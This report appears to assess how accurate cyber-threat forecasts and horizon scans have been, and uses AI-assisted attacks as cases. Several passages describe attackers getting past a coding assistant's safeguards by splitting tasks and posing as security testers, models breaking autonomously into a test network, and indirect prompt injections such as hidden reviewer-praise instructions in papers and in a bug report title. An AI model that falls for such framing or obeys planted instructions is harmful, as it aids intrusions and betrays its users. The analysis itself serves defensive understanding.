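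The forecast about finding and exploiting software flaws also looks right so far. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. ABC News also reports that AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. These examples mostly show defenders finding flaws. On November 3, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

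That seems to conflict with the "marked rise" the agency reported three weeks later, but both could be true. Attackers may have used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total. Some victims may also have reported incidents late.

The rise came about three months after a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) dates the warning to June 22, 2026, and reports that the agencies thought advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. The agencies also wrote, as Martin quotes, "The timeline is not years, it is months." If they meant the timeline for a noticeable rise in AI-assisted attacks, they were right. But they attached the line to a general claim that AI would transform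 attack and defence, and didn't specify an event that would show whether the claim was true. Almost any bad news in the second half of 2026 would have seemed to confirm it, so the warning can't count towards anyone's forecasting record, though it may have got executives to act.

The judgement about critical systems can't be settled either, because it applies only if defences lag or stay the same, and the agency gave no measure of that. Readers would learn little from scoring it anyway, because a 45% forecast gets a similar Brier score whether the event happens (0.30) or not (0.20).

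### Was any attack "fully automated" and "advanced"?

In May 2025 the NCSC judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period to 2027. It added, without a probability word, that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". This forecast would matter most to a security officer, and it is also the hardest to judge.

Six months later, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. It attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. To get past the model's safeguards, the attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping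 a security firm with a test.

Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. People also chose the targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

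Whether this disproves the forecast depends first on what "fully automated" means. A campaign can be 90% automated by number of tasks and still depend on people for the few decisions that determine whether it succeeds. The NCSC's remark about staying in the loop suggests it meant attacks with no skilled person involved. Skilled people were involved throughout the Anthropic case, so that campaign looks more like the "human-machine teaming" the NCSC predicted in the same paragraph.

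"Advanced" is harder to define because it could describe the attacker, the target or the technique. The group was state-sponsored and spied on large companies, which sounds advanced, but it relied mostly on freely available security tools. The new features were the attack's speed and the small amount of human effort involved.

The incidents of 2026 raise the same two questions. In October someone broke into systems at the European Commission, reportedly with Artex, the AI attack tool that the NCSC found was getting the most attention. Martin reports that the FBI warned of criminals and state-sponsored groups using it. Such tools may need less human help than the 2025 campaign did, but the NCSC describes the activity as noisy and easy to detect, which few people would call advanced. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* says that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and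 North Korea have used advanced agents throughout an attack. That supports "end-to-end", but it doesn't show that no people were involved. Anthropic belongs to the Forum, an industry group, so the Forum's statement may partly repeat Anthropic's own report.

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that challenge the forecast in another way. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. AISI designed the network, called Zero Energy, with the NCSC and followed many good security practices. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no planted route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

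*NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, an account from the trade site KBY Technologies, puts the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168 and the fastest time at 5 hours 18 minutes. Both successful models did original security research, forming and testing ideas and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its test networks. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used.

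The attack in this test was fully automated, and the techniques were arguably advanced. But nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and accidentally given them extra internal access, although they had no passwords. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. Whether the test counts depends on what the forecast means by "development". The test is strong evidence that somebody has built the ability, if that is the meaning, but it doesn't count if the word means that attackers have carried out such an attack.

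The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. As quoted by KBY Technologies, it cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the NCSC also called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet official security standards. That phrase isn't on the yardstick, and it could mean anything from a vague "possible" to a 75% chance. The NCSC added that a company's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date. This is a good reason to think the "technical surprise" in the 2025 forecast has happened, although nobody can prove it without a definition of the term.

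The 2025 judgement most naturally refers to a real attack on a defended network with no skilled person involved. No public report clearly describes such an attack, so on that reading the judgement has held so far, though it may not hold for long. Less than four weeks remain if "to 2027" means until the start of the year. If it means until the end, attackers have another twelve months, during which the NCSC says open models will likely gain abilities comparable to those in the test.

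### Two judgements scored

Scoring a forecast requires a single probability for each phrase. The midpoints of the yardstick's ranges are about 97.5% for "almost certain" and 30% for "unlikely". The table shows scores for the main judgement of 2024 and the automation judgement of 2025 under different readings.

| Judgement | Reading | Outcome by December 5, 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks | AI helped with some attacks and made them worse | Happened | 0.001 |
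| The same | Total attacks and total damage were higher than they would have been without AI | Probably happened, but nobody has measured it | None |
| 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely | A real attack on a defended network with no skilled person involved | No known case | 0.09 if this is still true at the deadline |
| The same | A real attack by a capable group in which AI did most of the work | Happened in 2025 | 0.49 |
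| The same | Someone built an AI system that can carry out such an attack in a test | Happened in 2026 | 0.49 |

For the same forecasts and events, the NCSC's average score depends on how its two judgements are read. If both are read favourably, the average is about 0.05, which is excellent. If the automation judgement counts as having happened, the average is about 0.25, the same as for someone who said 50% both times.

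The score depends much more on how the event is read than on the exact number behind "unlikely". At 25% instead of 30%, the automation judgement would score 0.06 or 0.56, depending on the reading, and at 35% it would score 0.12 or 0.42. A precise number would still have been useful, but less so than a clearer definition of the event.

The 2024 judgement has a nearly perfect score of 0.001 because, on the loose reading, the event was almost bound to happen. Criminals were already using AI when the NCSC made the forecast. An organisation could get a very good average score by publishing many such judgements while telling readers little they didn't already know. Even if everyone agreed on the readings, two scores would be far too few to show whether the NCSC forecasts well.

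### Rewriting a judgement so that it can be scored

The forecast about ransomware on critical infrastructure is still open, so there is time to agree on its meaning before anyone knows the answer. Three things in it are unclear. "AI-powered malware" could mean code that an AI model wrote beforehand, or malware that consults a model during the attack. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. And the agency hasn't said who would decide, which matters because victims often keep ransomware attacks quiet. A version that could be scored might read:

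> By December 31, 2028, will a ransomware attack disrupt a service in one of the UK's official critical infrastructure sectors, using malware that relied on an AI model during the attack to write code or choose its next step? The answer is yes if the NCSC or another UK government body publicly confirms such an attack by June 30, 2029, and no otherwise.

The date allows the "within two years" of the agency's own headline, plus six months for an investigation. Two recent attacks help to test the wording. In October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature in French supermarkets' refrigeration units. A similar attack in Britain would not count. Horne mentioned the French attack in the speech that launched the annual review and its warnings about AI, but said that it was not an AI attack and that the units were old and connected to the internet with default passwords. In December 2025, according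 to the UK and the EU, a Russian intelligence unit attacked Poland's energy grid. A similar attack on Britain would not count unless the attackers used ransomware, even if AI had helped them.

The NCSC's "highly likely" can't be reused for the new question, because a "yes" now requires both an attack and government confirmation of how it worked. Suppose there is an 85% chance of such an attack and, if one happens, a 40% chance of public confirmation in time. The probability of a "yes" is then 34% (0.85 × 0.40), which is "unlikely" on the yardstick. The agency could publish the probability of an attack for people who run power stations and hospitals, and the probability of a confirmed attack for people who want to check its record.

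## How accurate past scans and technology forecasts have been

The NCSC's record is too short to show whether it forecasts well, but researchers in conservation, medicine and defence have checked larger sets of old scans and forecasts. The success rates they found range from 14% to 89%, largely because they defined success differently. For example, a predicted technology can arrive decades early, or arrive on time but make no difference.

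### Finding issues early

In 2009, the first global horizon scan for conservation picked 15 little-known issues that might greatly affect biodiversity. In *Ten Years On* (2019), Sutherland and colleagues followed each issue through scientific papers and the news. Five appeared to have had widespread attention and effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged.

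The scan got 11 of 15 topics right (73%) if a moderate effect counts as a success, and 33% if only a widespread effect counts. With so few topics, a panel with a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 90% could easily have scored 11.

The people who ran the scan also judged it. In The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), they reported the view that the scans might be the most effective work their funder had ever paid for. A well-known scan can also prompt some of the papers and news stories that later make its topics look important. The review covered only the chosen topics, which is a bigger problem because readers can't tell how many rejected topics grew just as much, or what the panel never considered.

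Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) came closer to a full check in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*. They studied the National Horizon Scanning Centre, Britain's main early warning system for new medical technology. Three to five years after the centre made its predictions, experts judged which technologies had made an impact. Simpson and colleagues then assessed the accuracy of the predictions in the same way as that of a medical test.

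| Measure | Meaning | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of the technologies with an impact that the centre had flagged | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | Share of the others that it had correctly passed over | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged technologies that had an impact | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged technologies that had none | 98% | 92–99% |

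About six out of seven warnings were false alarms, mainly because few new technologies have much impact. This also makes the range for sensitivity wide, since correctly flagging five of seven high-impact technologies would produce these figures.

Simpson and colleagues call this accuracy acceptable. That is fair if following up a warning takes an afternoon, but not if each warning leads to an expensive purchase. They also note that the health service used the warnings to control which technologies spread, so a warning could look like a false alarm because the service had acted on it. The same would happen in AI security if a vendor fixed a flaw because a scan had flagged it.

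Other evaluations of health scans have used easier tests. Spain's scanners identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the main sources, Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, found that 31% had received a full official assessment, and that the scanners had identified each of these technologies three years before its assessment. That is a useful lead time, but the scan may have prompted some of the assessments. The analysis also doesn't report how many assessed technologies the scan had missed.

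Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, compared 20 technologies that their Singapore agency had assessed in depth with a Canadian agency's list of ten leading trends. Fourteen of the 20 matched, but the trends were as broad as "artificial intelligence for diagnostics", and both agencies could be wrong. Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, similarly used the drugs in other organisations' databases as a proxy for the drugs that mattered.

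*Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (2023), an English study, tracked 693 topics that horizon scanners had sent to the body that evaluates treatments for the health service. Officials gave priority to 94% of them, but by November 2021 they had suspended or ended work on about a fifth. These figures show that officials took the scanners' suggestions seriously, but they don't measure whether patients were better off or whether the scanners chose the right topics.

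### Predicting whether a technology will arrive

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), skipping subjects unfamiliar to them. After Kott and Perconti settled the disagreements, the average score was 0.76.

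Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, the technology had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment, anywhere in the world. They didn't require armies to have adopted it, because they wanted to judge the technology separately from politics and war.

Kott and Perconti's result depends on how they define success. It rises to 81% if half-true forecasts count as correct, and to 89% if a forecast only had to point to a promising and active line of research, so even a forecast of a weapon that nobody has managed to build can count as a success. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies* (2025), they give the accuracy as "76% or better". They acknowledge that they did not look for important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

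Forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. Those on sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Albright (2002) found a similar gap in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future*. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted 100 innovations for the last third of the century, and a panel later judged fewer than half of them "good and timely". But according to Kott and Perconti, about 80% of the predictions in computing and communications were correct. Albright attributed this to the steady rate at which computers were already improving and getting cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

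That is encouraging for AI security, which deals mostly with information technology. But these studies mainly show that people can predict which tools will exist, and criminals may ignore a working tool for years.

### Predicting when it will arrive

Researchers who also require the right date report much lower success rates. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1995 for 2020 would therefore count as a success if the event happened up to 7.5 years early or late. If the event happened in 2005, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success.

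Fye and colleagues studied about 300 forecasts. Those looking up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time, and those looking further ahead succeeded 14% of the time. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were better at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

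Mullins, one of the team, then ran a larger study of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins extracted 769 forecasts, on subjects from population to space travel, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. Of these, 152 (35%) succeeded under the 30% rule.

| Method | Successes | Success rate |
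|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in data | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without calculation | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Expert opinion appears to be by far the least accurate method, but 60 of its 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Accuracy also varied widely among documents that used the same method. Among those that extended trends in data, 68% of the forecasts in a NASA document were correct, compared with only 20% in one on agriculture. The differences in the table may therefore reflect these particular documents more than the methods.

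Mullins found success rates of 34% for forecasts looking ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer periods. But the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so similar success rates mean that forecasts further ahead missed by more years.

This doesn't explain why Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, while technology forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded 37% of the time under the same rule. The two studies drew on different documents, which may matter as much as the time horizon.

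| Study | Sample | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technology forecasts for 2020 | The technology existed by 2020 | 76% |
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 | A panel called the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts looking at least ten years ahead | The event came within 30% of the predicted time | 35% |
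| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The same 30% rule | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |

Even drug companies find it hard to predict when their own products will be licensed. They tell England's health horizon scanners when they expect to apply for a licence and when they expect to receive it. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compared these predictions with the actual dates for 123 drugs licensed between 2009 and 2013, counting a prediction as accurate if it was within a month. Companies were accurate for 44% of application dates, which they partly control, but only 24% of licence dates, which depend on the regulator. Most of the inaccurate predictions were too early.

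When drug companies predicted a licence date more than two years ahead, they were right 20% of the time (9 of 45), and two-thirds of these predictions were too early. Predictions made within two years of licensing were right 27% of the time (17 of 63). The paper's abstract gives this second figure as 65%, but its results section shows that 65% is the share of all accurate predictions that were made in those last two years. The sample also excludes drugs that never received a licence, so it leaves out the companies' worst mistakes. An analyst predicting when criminals will adopt an attack has no equivalent of a licence application or legal deadline to work from.

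### What forecasters got wrong about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred.

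| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

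These four mistakes aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all four. The forecasters didn't underestimate every technology, though. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still did not beat the trend rule. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such rules. Even so, analysts could usefully write down what the trend implies before adjusting it.

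The tournament's organisers had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term dangers to trust, but they found almost no correlation between that accuracy and those views.

A later group of forecasters did better on AI benchmarks, though not on cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who predicted end-of-2025 scores on five benchmarks.

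| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

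On Cybench, forecasters expected the score to rise by 27 percentage points, but it rose by 47. Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the miss, based on the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave. Some had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny.

The same people gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium, which it did. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it also did. A single event can't prove that 30% was too low, but many of them had based their reasoning on the mistaken belief that AI would give non-experts little useful help.

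The forecasters also misjudged AI's wider effects. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Half of them thought AI would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Few groups would be more inclined to expect rapid progress, yet they still underestimated AI's cyber skill and revenue. Unlike the NCSC, they weren't forecasting real attacks, so their record on Cybench is only indirect evidence of how well people predict attacks.

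The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows that panel members still disagree widely about future test scores. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they revise their 2025 forecasts of how AI will affect society by 2040. The revisions show how opinion is changing, but nobody can score them for accuracy yet.

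### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have also become much better at forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to search the news and estimate probabilities. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions from early 2026, covering subjects from petrol prices to company listings. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, and neither team could see the other's forecasts.

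For a yes-or-no question that ends in "yes", the score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. If the professionals had given a 50% chance to each outcome that occurred, these scores would correspond to the bots giving those outcomes about a 41% chance in 2025 and 49% in 2026. The spring 2026 gap could be due to chance, since its 95% range, from −4.87 to 2.37, includes zero.

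The questions differed between seasons, so some of the improvement may come from easier ones. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard. Most of the leading bots whose makers answered a survey used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that superforecasters working with AI are better than either alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Metaculus's results can't confirm or refute it because Metaculus did not test mixed teams.

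A security team can therefore use several bots as a cheap second opinion on a clearly worded question that will be settled within months, though the Metaculus team's accuracy began to fall once it had more than about ten bots. There is much less evidence that bots can estimate rare events years ahead. The bots were also given their questions, whereas the AI systems that Zhou and colleagues tested did poorly at finding early signals on their own.

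### Why forecasts are hard to check

Many old forecasts are too vague to score with confidence. The 1964 RAND report predicted that by 1984 the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka had fitted that description since 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. About 41% of the forecasts they checked needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

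Forecasters who score their own forecasts have a reason to score them generously. On the blog Hinesight, a futurist reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67%, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% exactly right and 3% wrong. Albright's panel, which judged other people's forecasts, gave a much lower figure. Generous scoring may not explain all of the gap, because the forecasts were different, but a team should have outsiders judge whether its forecasts came true.

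Some forecasts can't be checked because the measure they depend on is discontinued. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI's ability to persuade people, but OpenAI dropped the category before the end of the year. Other forecasts never had a date by which they could be checked. If a scan only lists an issue as important, its authors can always say that it will matter later. For example, the three conservation topics that had not emerged after ten years could still emerge.

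Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned Mullins's study, hoped to learn from records of past forecasts how far to trust long-range ones. Its report *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that the existing studies, including those by Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues, and Albright, share many of the same limitations. Mullins's results were also hard to learn from.

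A scanning team can fix one of these problems with little effort by keeping its rejected findings and checking a random sample of them later. Suppose a team flags 20 findings and rejects 280. Three years later, eight of the flagged findings have mattered, an apparent success rate of 40%. The team then checks 70 of the rejected findings and finds that two of them also mattered. That suggests about eight among all 280, so the scan caught only around half of what mattered. Because the sample contains just two such cases, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Checking all 280 would settle it.

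## Why signals mislead about impact

Checking rejected findings shows a team what its scan missed. For the people who receive the scan, the more common problem is that a flagged finding turns out to have no impact. This happens often even when the analysts have made no mistake.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a team scans 200 findings, ten of which will turn out to matter. The scan flags eight of those ten, but also wrongly flags 19 of the other 190.

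| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will matter | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Won't matter | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Only eight of the 27 flags (30%) are right, because unimportant findings are so common that a tenth of them outnumber all the important ones. Someone who hears that the scan "catches 80%" may assume that each flag has an 80% chance of being right, so a detection rate quoted without the number of false alarms is a reason for suspicion.

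Catching more of the important findings would barely raise the share of flags that are right. If the scan caught all ten, 34% of its flags would be right. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise the share to 46%, and applying a second, equally accurate check to only the 27 flags would raise it to 77%. But the second check would also discard some important findings, so the two together would catch only 64% of them. The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first, so a colleague who reads the same paper and trusts the same claim adds very little.

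### How often attackers use a published flaw

The share of findings that matter, 5% in this example, is the base rate. Nobody knows it for new attacks on AI, but researchers have estimated it for ordinary software flaws. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs et al., 2023) reports that attackers had tried to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. The true share is probably higher, because no set of sensors detects every attack.

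Jacobs and colleagues used these data to build a new version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes for free. EPSS gives every published flaw a probability, updated daily, that somebody will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. Its statistical model is trained on records of attempts that security companies detect, and it uses features that tend to precede an attempt, such as the product's maker, the flaw's age and whether anyone has published working attack code.

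FIRST compared two ways of choosing which flaws to fix, using attempts recorded in October 2023.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of fixed flaws that were attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more out of 10 | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

The severity score describes how much damage a flaw could do. A company that uses it to predict attacks has to fix more than half of all flaws, and 96% of the flaws it fixes weren't attacked that month. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) avoids most of that work but misses over a third of the attacked flaws.

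EPSS counts attempts whether or not they succeed, so a high score doesn't mean much harm will follow. It also covers only flaws with an entry in the public catalogue. A weakness common to all AI assistants may never get an entry, so the security officer can't look up the invoice attack. The 6.4% is a useful reminder that most published flaws attract no known attacks, but it would be a poor estimate for a flaw that is unusually easy to exploit or present in millions of machines.

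### From the laboratory to real use

Whether criminals use an attack that works in the laboratory depends on what it costs, whether something easier would do, and how quickly defenders will respond. The easier option can be years old. Securitricks' *9 Year-Old PHP Vulnerability Keeps Swinging* (2026) reports more than 80,000 attempts in 30 days to exploit a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a tool for testing websites' code. A criminal who can still break in that way has little reason to study new research.

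Adversarial examples are the best-known case of an AI attack that worked in the laboratory and had little use outside it. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition system mislabel a picture. Thousands of papers followed. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their image-recognition system misread the sign in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

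A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, as Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out the same year. Nobody has a full count of real attacks, but calculated changes of this kind appear to make up a very small share of them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, describes criminals getting past an AI phishing detector with simple tricks such as blurred or cropped logos. In a case in MITRE's catalogue, two people in China didn't need the research on calculated changes to fool a tax office's face-recognition check. They turned photographs they had bought into video and collected about $77 million.

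Reports of real-world use followed early demonstrations of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it in February 2023 on Bing's chatbot, among other products. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. In February 2026, someone published a tampered version of the coding tool Cline, and users downloaded that version about 4,000 times. According to Adnan Khan, who had reported the underlying flaw, the attacker got the publishing credentials by copying Khan's own test, which hid instructions in the title of a bug report for an AI agent to read.

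| | Adversarial images | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Technical skill, and often a copy of the model or many tries | Text that the assistant will read |
| Easier ways to the same end | Usually several | Fewer, once an assistant holds passwords or can make payments |
| What success brings | A wrong label | Anything the assistant is allowed to do |
| Defenders' options | Other sensors, or a person who checks | Filters and limits on access, but no complete fix |

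When a paper reports a success rate but not what the attack costs or what an attacker would gain, the reader should ask about both. The invoice attack is cheap and brings in money directly, but a thief can also send the accounts department an ordinary fake invoice.

Assessments of impact go out of date. In early 2023, a hijacked chatbot could do little except produce text, so an analyst could reasonably have rated prompt injection as a nuisance. It became more dangerous when companies connected assistants to email, code and payments, even though the attack had hardly changed. Adversarial images could likewise become worth an attacker's effort if AI agents that read screens come to control bank accounts.

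### A jump in ability and a gain in practice

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit security flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Many of the tests were also too easy to show a difference, since both models scored near the maximum.

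Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The organisations may have found more simply because they looked harder, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. A 262% rise means 3.6 times as many flaws, so if spending on the search had risen fourfold, each dollar would have found about 10% fewer flaws than before.

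Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. This was a very hard test because several AI scanners had already searched curl. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check whatever a model reports.

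Separating ability from practical gain requires comparing the new model with the old one on the same software, with the same budget and the same reviewers. Outsiders can seldom do this with a restricted model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Newer models have since broken into the institute's better-secured test network, though nobody was defending that network either.

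### Feared and recorded harm from the PHP flaws

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, the language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws together called PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) said the flaws let an outsider run code on a server "under the right conditions". Many people expected widespread break-ins within hours.

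| Measure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed installations possibly affected, October 30 | More than 22.6 million | Opportunities |
| Attempts that the network company Cloudflare saw by October 22 | Millions | Attackers' interest |
| Servers hit in a campaign by a China-linked group, reported November 25 | 25 | Harm |

The first figure comes from *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026), and the last from *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports the attempts and adds that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

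The fear came largely from treating every installation as an equally easy target. According to the security feed OffSeq, attackers had to fit the exploit to each PHP set-up, which made mass attacks difficult. But firewalls of the same model run identical software, so one exploit worked on many of them. The number of identical targets was a better guide to harm than the number of websites. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) adds that the finders had a complete exploit for one common way of running PHP and had concluded from the source code that other ways were also vulnerable.

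An analyst can guard against this error by asking what each large number counts and what must still happen before a loss occurs. The smallest number, 25 servers, can also mislead because it covers only one known campaign, and careful intruders may have left no trace elsewhere. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first fix was incomplete, so the count may still rise. The count also excludes disruption from the response, which led Japanese banks and airlines to take services offline.

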